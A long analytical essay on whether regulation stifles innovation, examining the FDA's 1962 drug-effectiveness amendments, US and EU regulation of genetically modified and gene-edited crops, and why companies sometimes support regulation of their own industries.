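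The last row of the table raises another doubt. Between 1960–61 and 1970–74, productivity fell eightfold in the United States and almost sevenfold in Britain, so most of the difference had disappeared. Grabowski and colleagues suggest that Britain's stricter law of 1971 was responsible. But they also assume a five-year delay between research and sale, which means companies had done much of the research for these drugs before 1971. Britain may instead have run out of easy discoveries a few years after the United States. Even so, the sharp American fall straight after 1962 is hard to explain without the law, and the third premise has better evidence here than it has for REACH or TSCA.

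### Which drugs went missing

The FDA first argued that the decline was an illusion. In 1974 Schmidt said that the number of truly important new drugs had been fairly stable for 22 years. Experts have never agreed on a list of important drugs, but most academic lists from the period show a decline, as does at least one earlier FDA ranking.

Sales figures also weaken Schmidt's argument. Drugs introduced in 1957–61 captured 20% of the market, compared with 5.5% for those introduced in 1967–71. The number of new drugs fell by 67% and their market share by 73%, so the drugs that were never introduced would probably have sold about as well as those that were. If the law had removed only marginal products, market share would have fallen much less.

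Sales are a poor measure of some losses, though, because a drug for a rare disease may sell little and still save lives. *Orphans in the Market* traces the idea of "orphan" drugs, which companies neglect because they expect too little profit, to the period after 1962, when clinical trials became more rigorous and more expensive. This loss is real, but it is an argument for helping companies develop such drugs rather than for selling them without proof that they work.

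William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the drugs available in the United States and Britain after 1962 and found a drug lag, meaning that American patients waited longer for several beneficial medicines. The lag was much greater for heart and circulation drugs than for antibiotics. Grabowski and colleagues suggest this is because it is presumably much easier to prove that an antibiotic works. Opponents of the bill therefore chose a poor example in penicillin. A drug that slightly lowers the risk of a heart attack would have been a better one, because its benefit only shows up in a large, long trial.

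Delaying a drug does less harm than keeping it off the market altogether, but patients can die while they wait. The FDA's average approval time for a new drug rose from 7 months before the law to 27 months by 1967. Stricter evidence requirements caused only part of this increase. John Connor of Merck complained that Congress had refused to pay for a 25% increase in FDA staff that Kennedy had announced, and Lilly's medical director described a single application as a stack of paper six feet tall. The agency had also been unwilling to accept foreign trials, so companies had to repeat them in the United States. Hiring more reviewers, which companies later agreed to fund through user fees, and accepting more foreign evidence could have shortened the delay without lowering the standard of proof.

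### The review of older drugs

The best evidence for requiring proof of effectiveness comes from the drugs that companies sold before the requirement existed. In 1966 the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* describes how the Academy divided 180 specialists into 30 panels. They rated each claim on a scale from "effective" through "probably effective" and "possibly effective" to "ineffective". In their 1969 report they called the quality of the evidence poor, according to a later FDA regulation.

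Karst (2016), in *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*, reproduces figures that the FDA gave to Congress. The review covered about 3,400 products, which companies recommended for more than 16,000 uses. By 1984 the agency had found about 2,225 of them effective for at least one use:

(3,400 − 2,225) ÷ 3,400 = 35%

About a third of the products had therefore not been shown to work for anything. The share of unproven claims may well have been higher, because a product with five recommended uses passed if it worked for one. The problem also extended beyond the reviewed products, since the FDA estimated that each had five identical or similar products on the market.

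These figures are hard to reconcile with Peltzman's estimate that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because Peltzman looked only at new substances, while the review included combinations of existing ones. A product that worked could also fail the review if nobody had done a good study of it. But doctors were still prescribing some of the failed products after more than 20 years on sale. Peltzman had assumed that doctors and patients would notice when a drug didn't work and stop buying it. If they often failed to notice, as the review suggests, steady sales are weak evidence that a drug works, and the estimate of a 5–10% tax is probably too high.

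Companies resisted giving up these products. Panalba, which the Academy had called hazardous in its study, was one of the Upjohn Company's most popular drugs. Mintz (1969) reports that Upjohn sued when the FDA moved to take it off the market.

The review also took far longer than anyone intended. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision from 27 May 2026, almost 64 years after the amendments, on tablets combining oestrogen and androgen hormones. A few cases are still open, including one on amphetamines, and the drugs can stay on sale in the meantime. Makers of drugs already on the market therefore benefit from every delay, even though the law put the burden of proof on them, which Congress never fully did for makers of old chemicals.

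### Controlled trials and the market for good drugs

Before 1962 the FDA often had no reliable way to judge a drug. Robert Temple, who joined the agency in 1972, said in an FDA article that it had worked without standards or controlled trials and had "little good evidence of benefit to weigh against risk". Nearly every drug has side effects, so whether its risks are acceptable depends on its benefits. A drug that damages the liver may be acceptable if it cures cancer, but not if it does nothing. The FDA historian John Swann says the agency had already ruled in some cases that a drug could not be safe unless it was effective. The 1962 amendments made effectiveness a general requirement and controlled trials a routine part of drug development.

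Reliable evidence may also help innovation. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* quotes the researcher William Beaver, who wrote that a controlled trial separates the few true advances from "a legion of false leads". Companies can then build on the advances and stop spending money on the rest. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA, has argued that regulation can also help by giving doctors reason to trust new drugs. When doctors can't tell a good new drug from a worthless one, the makers of both can promise the same results, and doctors may reasonably avoid new drugs. Approval by a regulator they trust gives them the confidence to prescribe, which rewards companies for developing drugs that work.

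The argument that higher standards encourage better drugs is sound, but there is little direct evidence for it. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites research that found higher standards increase the incentive to develop more innovative drugs and tend to accompany success in international markets. *Need for NAMs*, a review of more than half a century of failures in drug development, mentions the argument that strict rules make companies choose drug candidates more carefully, so more of them succeed. Evidence from the first decade after 1962 does not support this. In the 1950s about one in three drugs that entered human trials reached the market, but by the mid-1970s fewer than one in ten did. New drugs also did not win larger market shares than before. Any benefit to innovation came later or was too small to offset the higher cost of each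 drug.

Companies might also have run good trials without a law. In the discussion on Econlib, Henderson argues that producers in many other industries test their products voluntarily, and another reader suggests that private firms could sell evaluations to insurers and doctors. Alan Goldhammer, who used to work in the drug industry, replies that credit-rating agencies are a discouraging example of private evaluation, and doubts that an independent body could review drugs as efficiently as the FDA. The record before 1962 supports Goldhammer, since companies were free to run controlled trials then and the Academy's panels still found the evidence poor. But insurers now have more power to demand proof than they did in the 1950s, so private testing might work better today.

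### Deaths from delay

Critics of the FDA argue that the law has caused many more deaths than it prevented. Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023) refers to an "invisible graveyard" of people who would have lived if the agency had approved a good drug sooner. Nobody can name these people, so regulators face little blame for their deaths and have a reason to err towards delay. Delaying a good drug is the kind of false positive that Sunstein says people overlook.

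Hooper and Henderson blame the effectiveness requirement for six decades of lost lives. They cite estimates that the cost of developing an approved drug rose from $179 million in the 1970s to $2.56 billion in the 2000s and early 2010s, in 2013 dollars. Most of this 14-fold increase must have causes other than the requirement. The British comparison suggests that the 1962 law roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug in the decade after it passed. A single change in the law cannot explain why costs kept growing by 7.5% a year long afterwards, although the FDA may have applied the law more strictly over time.

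*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) adds an argument from off-label prescribing, in which doctors use an approved drug for a purpose the FDA has not reviewed. It treats this as a relatively unregulated market that can be compared with the regulated one. The comparison helps in judging how well doctors manage without official proof for each use, but it is weaker evidence on whether to abolish the requirement to prove effectiveness, because an off-label drug has already passed the FDA's tests of safety and effectiveness for another use.

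Writing in 2021 with evidence from the Covid-19 pandemic, Mulligan argues that the faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits" for health and the economy. He also points out that when people lack an approved product, they turn to substitutes outside the FDA's control, which may be unsafe or useless and which nobody has to test. A delay meant to protect people from an unproven vaccine can therefore expose them to even less proven remedies. This strengthens the case for fast reviews, but not for abandoning proof of effectiveness, since the vaccines went through large controlled trials before the FDA authorised them.

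Mulligan's other case concerns generic drugs, the cheap copies that Kefauver had wanted doctors to prescribe. From 2017, the FDA made it easier for new manufacturers to enter this market. Approvals rose from 54 a month in the two years before to 73 a month in the two years after, and prescription prices, which had been rising faster than inflation, began to fall behind it. Cheaper copies reduce the profits companies can expect from inventing a drug, so Mulligan calculates that the change discouraged innovation, but he concludes that consumers gained more from lower prices than they lost in new medicines. By the same reasoning, the drugs lost after 1962 do not by themselves show that the amendments were a mistake. Whether they were depends on the fourth premise, and Peltzman's answer to it assumed that few of the older drugs were useless.

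## Genetically modified crops in the United States and Europe

The fourth premise of the argument from innovation is that the products lost to a rule are worth more than the harm the rule prevents. This premise is easier to test for genetically modified (GM) crops than for most products, because American farmers have planted them on a huge scale since 1996 while European farmers have planted very few. The American experience therefore gives some idea of the benefits Europe missed and the harms it avoided.

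A GM crop carries genetic changes that scientists made in a laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. Most GM crops on the market are herbicide-tolerant, insect-resistant or both. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller that the farmer sprays over the whole field. Insect-resistant crops produce a protein that kills certain pests and comes from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt).

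### Monsanto's request for regulation

In late 1986 four executives of Monsanto, the leading company in agricultural biotechnology, visited Vice President George Bush at the White House and asked for federal rules on GM food. According to *Biotechnology Food*, a New York Times investigation (Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen 2001), Monsanto had nothing to sell yet, and its executives feared that a nervous public would reject the technology unless the government supervised it. "We told him that we have to be regulated," recalled Leonard Guarraia, who was at the meeting.

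The request was part of a wider plan. A Monsanto strategy paper from October 1986 listed environmental groups and opportunistic politicians among the main obstacles, and proposed recruiting critics as regular advisers. Former executives said they were confident the food was safe overall, but thought it reasonable to worry about allergens, unknown toxins and environmental effects.

Monsanto had been lobbying for some time before the meeting with Bush. William Ruckelshaus, then head of the EPA, had doubted that his agency should regulate field tests. According to people who attended an early meeting, he agreed only after Monsanto's executives raised the prospect of congressional hearings. President Reagan approved the government's main policy, the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, in June 1986, so the later meeting with Bush could not have produced it.

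Other companies wanted clarity as well as public confidence. Several old laws might apply to their products, and they had complained to Washington about overlapping reviews. The White House promised industry "a measure of regulatory certainty" when it announced the framework (Reagan Library, 1986). The industry's trade association endorsed the framework after studying it for three months, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Biotech companies 'flash a thumbs-up' on US guidelines*. Jeremy Rifkin, the best-known opponent of biotechnology, sued to stop what he called "industry guidelines, rubber stamped by the Reagan administration". The official who had led work on the framework denied that industry had any direct input, but this is hard to reconcile with the account of the Ruckelshaus meeting.

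### Judging the product instead of the process

The framework created no new law. TIME summed up the 475-page document as a decision that biotechnology needed no new regulations, only better coordination of the existing ones. The framework's central principle is that regulators should judge a product by its characteristics and risks, regardless of how it was made. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) checks whether a plant could harm other plants, the EPA regulates any pesticide the plant produces, and the FDA is responsible for food safety.

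There is a good scientific argument for this approach, since a potato with too much natural toxin is dangerous whether the toxin came from genetic engineering or ordinary breeding. But old laws can only address the risks they were written for. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) explains that once USDA finds that a crop is not a plant pest, it must release the crop from regulation. USDA can't refuse on the grounds that farmers will spray more weedkiller on the crop.

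In practice, American regulators never completely ignored how a crop was made. USDA's 1987 rules apply only to genetically engineered organisms, mainly those with DNA from a plant pest, and the developer must show that its crop poses no plant-pest risk. These rules were not much of an obstacle. By 1999 USDA had issued about 887 permits and accepted some 4,400 notifications, mostly for field tests, according to the National Research Council's *Genetically Modified Pest-Protected Plants* (2000). Companies had also filed 69 petitions to free a crop from regulation. USDA approved 50, and the other 19 were incomplete, void or withdrawn.

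Regulation did not always reassure people. In 1987 the EPA allowed a company to spray strawberry and potato plants with bacteria engineered to protect them from frost. To fit the case into pesticide law, the agency had to classify frost as a pest, and its rules required protective clothing. Photographs of scientists spraying fields in what looked like spacesuits caused alarm around the world.

### The turn to lighter oversight

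Monsanto's strategy changed after Robert Shapiro took over its agricultural division in 1990. The new managers believed that science had disproved the fears about GM food, and they dropped the company's slow consultation with critics. They wanted fewer barriers to the market, and the White House was sympathetic.

Vice President Dan Quayle chaired the Council on Competitiveness, whose task was to keep regulatory burdens low. From January 1990 the Council had a working group on biotechnology, which helped develop two policy statements. *Biotechnology Regulation* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, called the second statement, of February 1992, "substantially different" from the first, of 1990. Under the 1992 statement, agencies were to use their discretion to regulate only where there was evidence of unreasonable risk, which moved the burden of proof towards the regulator.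 It is unclear how much of this change came from the Council, because its staff refused to speak to the auditors. The final version included most of the EPA's comments on the draft.

Quayle announced the policy on GM food in May 1992, promising to spare biotechnology "unnecessary regulation". The FDA would treat a GM food like any other unless it contained something unusual for that food. A company needed formal approval only if the added substance was not generally recognised as safe, and the company made the initial judgement. The FDA encouraged companies to consult it but did not require consultation or GM labels.

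Some FDA scientists objected. Louis Pribyl, a microbiologist, wrote that industry had no data to support its "pet idea" that genetic engineering has no worrying unintended effects. The head of the agency's veterinary centre wanted tests and a government review of every GM food before sale. Monsanto's executives had found the same concerns reasonable six years earlier.

Companies did submit their safety data to the FDA, so the voluntary system's lack of legal force was a bigger weakness than any lack of information. In January 2001 the FDA proposed to make notification mandatory, but it never finalized the rule, and it reaffirmed the voluntary system in 2024.

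### European approval and the halt of 1998–2004

EU law starts from the process. A directive of 1990 and its successor of 2001 cover any organism whose genes somebody has altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. The reasoning is precautionary: a new technique may have effects that nobody has thought to look for, so regulators should check each product before its release. A company that wants to sell a GM crop goes through four steps:

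1. It submits safety data and a method for detecting the crop.
2. The European Food Safety Authority assesses the risks.
3. The Commission drafts a decision, and national governments vote on it.
4. If neither side reaches the required majority, the Commission decides.

The last two steps are political, and governments have regularly failed to agree even when the Authority found no safety problem.

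The EU stopped approving new GM products in October 1998. Europeans had recently learned that mad cow disease could kill people, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, and many distrusted their food regulators. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM products. The EU adopted such rules in 2003 and resumed approvals in May 2004 with a type of sweetcorn that could be imported but not grown there.

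The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel ruled in 2006. It found that the halt had caused "undue delay" in approvals, including for 24 of the 27 products it examined. It also found that six national governments had banned crops the EU had already approved without basing the bans on proper risk assessments. The panel did not rule against precaution as such, and it did not decide whether GM crops were safe or whether Europe could require approval for each one.

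The ruling changed little in European farming. The EU has approved dozens of GM crops for import, but its farmers grow only one, an insect-resistant maize called MON 810 that the EU approved in 1998. Since 2015 governments have been able to ban cultivation on grounds other than safety, such as land use or farm policy. Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA* (2021) quotes a count of nineteen countries that ban the maize in all or part of their territory.

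### Gene editing and the law of 2026

Gene-editing tools such as CRISPR change DNA at a chosen place, often without adding a gene from another species. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that crops made with such new techniques fall under the GM directive. The directive exempts older methods of mutation breeding, in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and keep the useful mutants. Europe therefore exempted the familiar, less precise method and put the regulatory burden on its newer competitor, as the United States had done with old and new chemicals in 1976.

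The court made the distinction because the older methods had a long safety record. But the rule was hard to enforce, because laboratories often cannot tell an edited plant from one with the same natural mutation. A 2021 Commission study concluded that the old law was unfit for edited plants and that its requirements could be disproportionate.

On 17 June 2026, the European Union adopted its *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products*, which divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, judged by the type, size and number of genetic changes. Once authorities verify that a plant qualifies, it is exempt from GM law. All other edited plants belong to category 2 and still need a risk assessment and authorisation, with some adjustments. Plants with genes from species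 they can't breed with stay under the old GM law.

The law excludes herbicide-tolerant plants from category 1, however small the genetic change, because they can lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying. It also excludes plants that make insecticides, because the insecticides may harm pollinators. Developers must show that each plant meets the category 1 criteria, but they don't have to test it for safety. Seed must carry a label, but food from category 1 plants need not, as the Slovenian government emphasized in *Slovenia not in favour of the agreement on the proposal* (2025).

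According to the European Commission, the law entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and the old rules continue until then. The Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* sets out plans to adopt the necessary technical rules early in 2028. By the time the law applies, developers will have waited almost exactly ten years since the court's judgment.

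The law still faces opposition. Six governments voted against it in April 2026 and three abstained, according to the Council of the EU. Slovakia has since asked the Court of Justice to annul it, and German organic breeders have filed a case at the EU's General Court, as GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports. SAFE (2026), a food campaign group, supports Slovakia's argument that the 2018 judgment requires the same rules for edited plants as for other GM crops. This argument is weak on its own, because the court was interpreting a directive that lawmakers are free to change. The Slovak groups that called for the case also argue that the law violates the precautionary principle, according to TASR's *PM Fico*. This challenge is more serious because the principle is part of the EU treaty.

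In 2020 the United States Department of Agriculture (USDA) exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced, and it reported that reviews under the new rule took about 41 days on average. A federal court struck the rule down in December 2024, restoring the older regulations. In May 2026 USDA asked the public, in its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), whether it should keep distinguishing engineered from conventional plants at all. In June it sent the White House a replacement rule, with new exemptions, for review, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026).

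Europe has probably not lost many edited crops yet. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026), which favours the reform, counts more than 1,000 studies of edited crops but only about ten varieties that regulators have approved for sale, across five countries. These include a Japanese tomato meant to help control blood pressure and a Chinese wheat that resists mildew. A larger loss would come from research that European breeders never began, which is harder to count.

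### Safety findings and lapses

The most thorough safety review is *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), by a committee of the US National Academies. The committee examined more than 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops then on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. It also compared long-term trends in cancer, obesity, kidney disease, allergies and other conditions in North America, where people had eaten GM food for 20 years, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten little. It found no differences that suggested harm from GM food. This comparison could miss a small effect, because diets and medical care differ in many other ways, but it should have shown a large one.

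European research supports the same conclusion. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 130 research projects that the EU had funded over 25 years and concluded that GM crops are not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. In 2012 a French team led by Gilles-Éric Séralini reported tumours in rats that ate GM maize, but the journal retracted the paper because the groups of rats were too small to support any conclusion. The EU then funded a larger two-year study of the same type of maize, and in 2019 that study found no adverse effects.

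These findings apply to crops that companies had tested and regulators had at least looked at. In the 1990s the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred added a Brazil nut gene to soybeans to improve them as animal feed. In tests, the new protein caused reactions in blood from people with nut allergies, and Pioneer abandoned the soybean. The good safety record is therefore a reason not to treat GM crops as unusually dangerous, but it doesn't show that testing them is unnecessary.

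The American system's best-known failure was StarLink, an insect-resistant maize. In 1998 the EPA approved it only for animal feed, because its Bt protein broke down slowly in digestion and might cause allergies. This restriction depended on farmers and grain merchants keeping StarLink apart from other maize. In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups found StarLink in taco shells, and food companies recalled hundreds of products. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tested 28 people who had reported possible allergic reactions and found no evidence that StarLink had caused them.

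The economic damage was easier to establish. The economists Colin Carter and Aaron Smith estimated in 2007 that StarLink had lowered the price of American maize by 6.8% for at least a year, although farmers had planted it on less than 1% of the maize area. In 2006 traces of an unapproved GM rice turned up in American exports, and Bayer, which owned the rice, later agreed to pay rice growers $750 million. In both cases the main victims were farmers who had not planted the crop.

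### Planted area, yields and pesticides

Farmers worldwide planted a record 216 million hectares of GM crops in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. In the United States, GM varieties make up more than 90% of maize, soybeans and cotton. The French safety agency Anses puts the EU's total for 2024 at 70,317 hectares, nearly all of it in Spain. The worldwide area that year was about 210.7 million hectares, so the EU's share was:

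70,317 ÷ 210.7 million = 0.03%

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review | Mainly plant-pest, pesticide or food risks | Genetic modification |
| Food safety review | Voluntary consultation | Compulsory, before sale |
| GM area in 2024 | About 75 million hectares | 70,317 hectares |
| Average approval time | 6.8 years, including field trials (1998–2015) | 4.8 years, mostly for imports (1996–2015) |

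The evidence on yields is mixed. The National Academies found that insect-resistant crops reduced losses where pests were severe, but found no sign in national statistics that GM crops had made American yields grow faster. Jayson Lusk and colleagues later compared counties and adjusted for weather, which can hide the benefit of a new seed. They estimated in 2018 that GM maize had raised yields by about 17%. In 2014 Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined the results of 147 studies from around the world and found that GM crops had, on average, raised yields by 22% and reduced pesticide use by 37%. The gains were largest in developing countries, where farmers often have few other means of controlling pests.

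The effect of GM crops on pesticide use depends on the trait. Edward Perry and colleagues (2016) compared American farmers who planted GM crops between 1998 and 2011 with those who did not. Growers of insect-resistant maize used 11% less insecticide. Growers of herbicide-tolerant maize used about 1% less herbicide, but growers of herbicide-tolerant soybeans used 28% more. When the researchers weighted the soybean herbicides by their environmental impact, the difference disappeared, because glyphosate, the main one, is less toxic than many of those it replaced.

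That advantage has shrunk. Farmers relied so heavily on glyphosate that many weeds became resistant to it, which the National Academies called a major agricultural problem. Seed companies responded with crops that tolerate other herbicides as well. One of these herbicides, dicamba, can drift onto neighbouring fields, and in 2017 it damaged an estimated 1.5 million hectares of American soybeans that could not tolerate it. In August 2026 USDA released from regulation a Monsanto maize that tolerates dicamba and three other herbicides and partly tolerates glyphosate. USDA did so because the maize is unlikely to pose a greater plant-pest risk than ordinary maize, according to APHIS's *USDA Deregulates Corn Engineered for Multiple Herbicide Resistance* (2026). The EPA regulates the herbicides themselves, but neither agency decides whether farming should depend on them so heavily.

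### Approval costs and large seed companies

Getting a GM crop to market is slow and expensive in both the United States and Europe. In a 2011 survey for the industry association CropLife International, companies reported that a new GM trait cost $136 million and took about 13 years from discovery to sale. Regulatory tests and approvals in all the main markets accounted for about $35 million of this, roughly a quarter. Regnault-Roger and colleagues put the cost of meeting the EU's requirements at several tens of millions of euros, and say that this effectively limits the market to large multinationals.

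The United States does not clearly approve genetically modified crops faster than the EU. Richard Smart and colleagues found in 2017 that approval had taken an average of 6.8 years in the United States since 1998 and 4.8 years in the EU. The American figure includes years of field trials, while most of the European applications were to import crops that companies had already tested elsewhere. But American approvals before 1998 had taken only 3.6 years on average, so approval under the light oversight of 1992 did not remain as quick as its supporters had hoped.

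The halt in approvals affected European research. A 2003 review by the European Commission's research centre found that notifications of field trials fell by 76% between 1998 and 2001. About 60% of the companies surveyed had cancelled GM research projects, which they blamed on unclear rules and an uncertain market. This is good evidence for the third premise, that a rule's costs reduce the number of new products, although it doesn't show how many of the cancelled projects would have succeeded.

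High approval costs favour large companies, but they do not fully explain why so few seed companies are left. USDA economists reported in 2023 that Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, and Corteva supplied the seed for about 72% of the American maize area and 66% of the soybean area. Between 1990 and 2020, seed prices for mainly GM crops rose by 463%, while crop prices rose by 56%. This happened under the American system, the lighter of the two, and patents and mergers contributed to it. Europe's new law allows patents on gene-edited plants, except for traits that occur in nature. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) mentions safeguards against market concentration, including farmers' right to save and replant seed.

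### Shoppers, supermarkets and trust

European shoppers bought GM food at first. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling purée made from GM tomatoes, clearly labelled and priced below the ordinary kind. They sold about 1.8 million cans. Sales collapsed after a scare over GM potatoes in 1998, and by the end of 1999 the main British chains had removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products, although no law required it. In 2012 BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters from Germany to the United States, saying that most European consumers, farmers and politicians did not accept the technology.

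Buyers have also stopped GM products in the United States. Monsanto withdrew an insect-resistant potato in 2001 after McDonald's and large food processors refused to buy it, although it was legal. In 2004 the company shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat because farmers feared losing export customers.

Animal feed helps separate the effect of the rules from the effect of consumer demand. The EU imports large amounts of GM soybeans for feed and does not require a label on meat, milk or eggs from animals fed on them. Spanish farmers are allowed to grow GM maize and sell it for feed, and they grow most of Europe's crop. Guerrero (2025), in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, also calls Spain a major consumer of GM feed. GM crops therefore sell in Europe where approval is possible and shoppers see no label, but supermarkets have kept GM food off the shelves where a label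 is compulsory.

Regulation and consumer resistance reinforced each other in keeping GM crops out of Europe. Labels let shoppers refuse GM food, and the expectation that they would gave supermarkets a reason not to stock it and companies less reason to apply for approval. GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* reports that a coalition suing over the new law attributes the absence of GM crops in Europe to consumers and the market. This is only partly true, because national bans stopped farmers from growing even maize for animal feed.

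People also disagree about whether light American rules reduced public trust in the industry. Rifkin called the 1992 food policy the turning point and told the New York Times that compulsory tests and labels would have made it harder to mobilise opposition. Thomas Urban, a former head of Pioneer Hi-Bred, thought that Monsanto should have insisted on labels. Henry Miller, who had handled biotechnology at the FDA, said that the agencies had done exactly what agribusiness asked and that "food biotech is dead". He was wrong about the area planted, which has grown enormously since 2001, but most of the crop goes into feed, fuel, fibre and processed ingredients, and few companies sell a GM food that shoppers would choose for its own qualities.

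Many Americans are sceptical too. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2015, 57% of American adults said GM food was generally unsafe, compared with 11% of scientists. But strict rules did not produce trust in Europe either. Some of the suspicion also began before 1992, with the frost-resistant strawberries and a Monsanto hormone that made cows produce more milk. The first products brought shoppers no obvious benefit, whereas few patients objected to insulin from GM bacteria.

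The best evidence that more openness would have helped comes from Vermont, which required labels on GM food in 2016. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compared opinion there with opinion in the rest of the country and found that labelling reduced opposition to GM food by 19%. The industry had resisted labels for more than 20 years, arguing that they would frighten people. Labelling might not have had the same effect in Britain in 1999 as it did in Vermont.

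### Golden Rice

The strongest accusation against precaution concerns Golden Rice, which was modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of this vitamin blinds and kills many children in poor countries. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced the rice in 2000, but no government allowed commercial planting until the Philippines did in 2021. A Philippine appeals court revoked the permits in 2024. Potrykus has blamed the regulation of GM crops for thousands of deaths.

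In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over the previous decade because of the delay in approving Golden Rice. They calculated that the delay made economic sense only if the Indian government believed the rice would impose costs of at least $199 million a year.

The estimate assumes that a useful product was ready early in the 2000s. The first version had only 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene and related substances per gram. A version with up to 37 micrograms appeared in 2005, and breeders then had to transfer the trait into local varieties. The International Rice Research Institute, which led this work, reported that its leading candidate yielded less than the local varieties in field trials. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover therefore blame breeding problems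 more than activists or regulators. They add that vitamin A deficiency among young Filipino children fell from 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008 without the rice, while the country was handing out supplements and fortifying food.

Supporters reply that regulation caused some of the breeding problems. Regulators approve one particular insertion of the gene, so developers had to choose one early and lost years when their choice turned out badly. This is plausible. Protesters also destroyed a Philippine trial field in 2013. The 1.4 million years of healthy life are best read as an upper estimate of what India lost to regulation. But even a tenth of that would be 140,000 years, and opponents have not shown that the rice would have done comparable harm.

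### Harm avoided and benefits delayed

European precaution has prevented no detectable harm to health, since Americans have eaten the same crops for 30 years without any measurable effect. Regulators in 1998 did not have that evidence, so a temporary halt was easier to defend then than a ban is now. Europe had time to learn from the American experience, but most European governments kept their bans as evidence of safety accumulated.

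The case for precaution is stronger on the environment. From 2000 to 2002 the British government tested herbicide-tolerant crops in about 60 fields of each type, with the GM variety on one half of each field and a conventional variety on the other. The GM beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and weed seeds than the conventional crops, and so less food for insects and birds, while the GM maize had more. The government then refused to approve the beet and rape. It approved the maize with conditions, but Bayer then abandoned it as uneconomic. The tests identified harm from the weedkiller, and the American system had no equivalent step before approval.

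On the other side, the economists Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Mose Wingender compared yields across countries and crops as GM seed became available. They estimated in 2023 that without GM crops the world would have needed 3.4% more cropland to produce the same amount in 2019, and that bans on growing them had kept the gain to a third of its potential. Poor countries would benefit most from lifting the bans. Europe lost less because it could afford to import feed and its farmers had less need of the available traits. A study of Spanish farms found that insect-resistant maize raised yields by about 12% in a province with many pests, but made little difference in two others.

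The fourth premise is therefore well supported for insect-resistant crops, which raise yields where pests are severe and reduce spraying. It is much weaker for herbicide-tolerant crops, whose early advantages have faded as weeds have become resistant. Europe's new law excludes herbicide-tolerant edited plants for this reason, but it also excludes edited plants that make their own insecticide, because of the possible danger to pollinators. The National Academies found that fields of Bt crops generally had more insect diversity than similar fields sprayed with synthetic insecticides, so growing these plants may protect pollinators better than excluding them.

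## When an industry supports its own regulation

The fifth premise of the argument from innovation is that no other rule would protect as well at a smaller loss. Companies sometimes undercut this premise by offering to accept a different rule. They may ask for one national law in place of many state laws, or for faster decisions in return for paying the regulator's costs. Such an offer can produce a better law than either side first proposed, but companies can also use it to weaken or delay a law.

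### Support, silence and opposition

A company offers conditional support when it will back a regulation only if lawmakers agree to a stated change or concession. This differs from endorsing a bill, which means backing it as written.

A company's silence is harder to interpret. In *Breaking ranks*, Drahos (2025) uses 71 interviews to trace how US oil and gas companies responded to federal rules on leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, from 2014 to 2021. He treats a silent company as sharing its trade association's position. Under President Obama, a few companies privately favoured the rules, but none said so publicly while their associations fought them, and this silence helped the opponents.

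A company can also favour regulation in general while doing little to get it passed. In 2018 ExxonMobil helped found a group that promotes a US carbon tax starting at $40 a ton. In 2021 Greenpeace secretly filmed one of the company's lobbyists, who said that a carbon tax would never happen but was a useful talking point. The chief executive replied that the remarks did not represent the company's position.

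In *How foes become allies*, Vormedal and Meckling (2023) call support "sincere" if it fits a company's business interests, and "strategic" if the company would rather have no rule but thinks it can't prevent one. They consider ExxonMobil's support at least partly sincere, because the tax would have moved electricity generation from coal to natural gas, which ExxonMobil sells. But a company can stand to gain from a law and still do little to get it passed.

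### Why companies ask for rules

Companies that operate in many places often want one rule instead of several. Dominion Energy, which runs pipelines across state borders, said in 2019 that it would prefer "a consistent and rigorous national standard" on methane to differing state rules. The American chemical industry had the same motive for the 2016 bargain. *Home State Effect*, by Meckling and colleagues, argues that state policies can also change what companies want from national policy, by forcing them to absorb the cost of regulation early.

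Rules can also protect a reputation that companies share. Leaks from badly run wells damaged the reputation of natural gas as a whole, and BP said voluntary action by a few companies would not satisfy investors, customers or politicians. The number of investors pressing oil companies about methane grew from 37 in 2015, with $100 billion in assets, to 140 in 2019, with over $5.5 trillion. Public trust was also why Monsanto asked for regulation in 1986.

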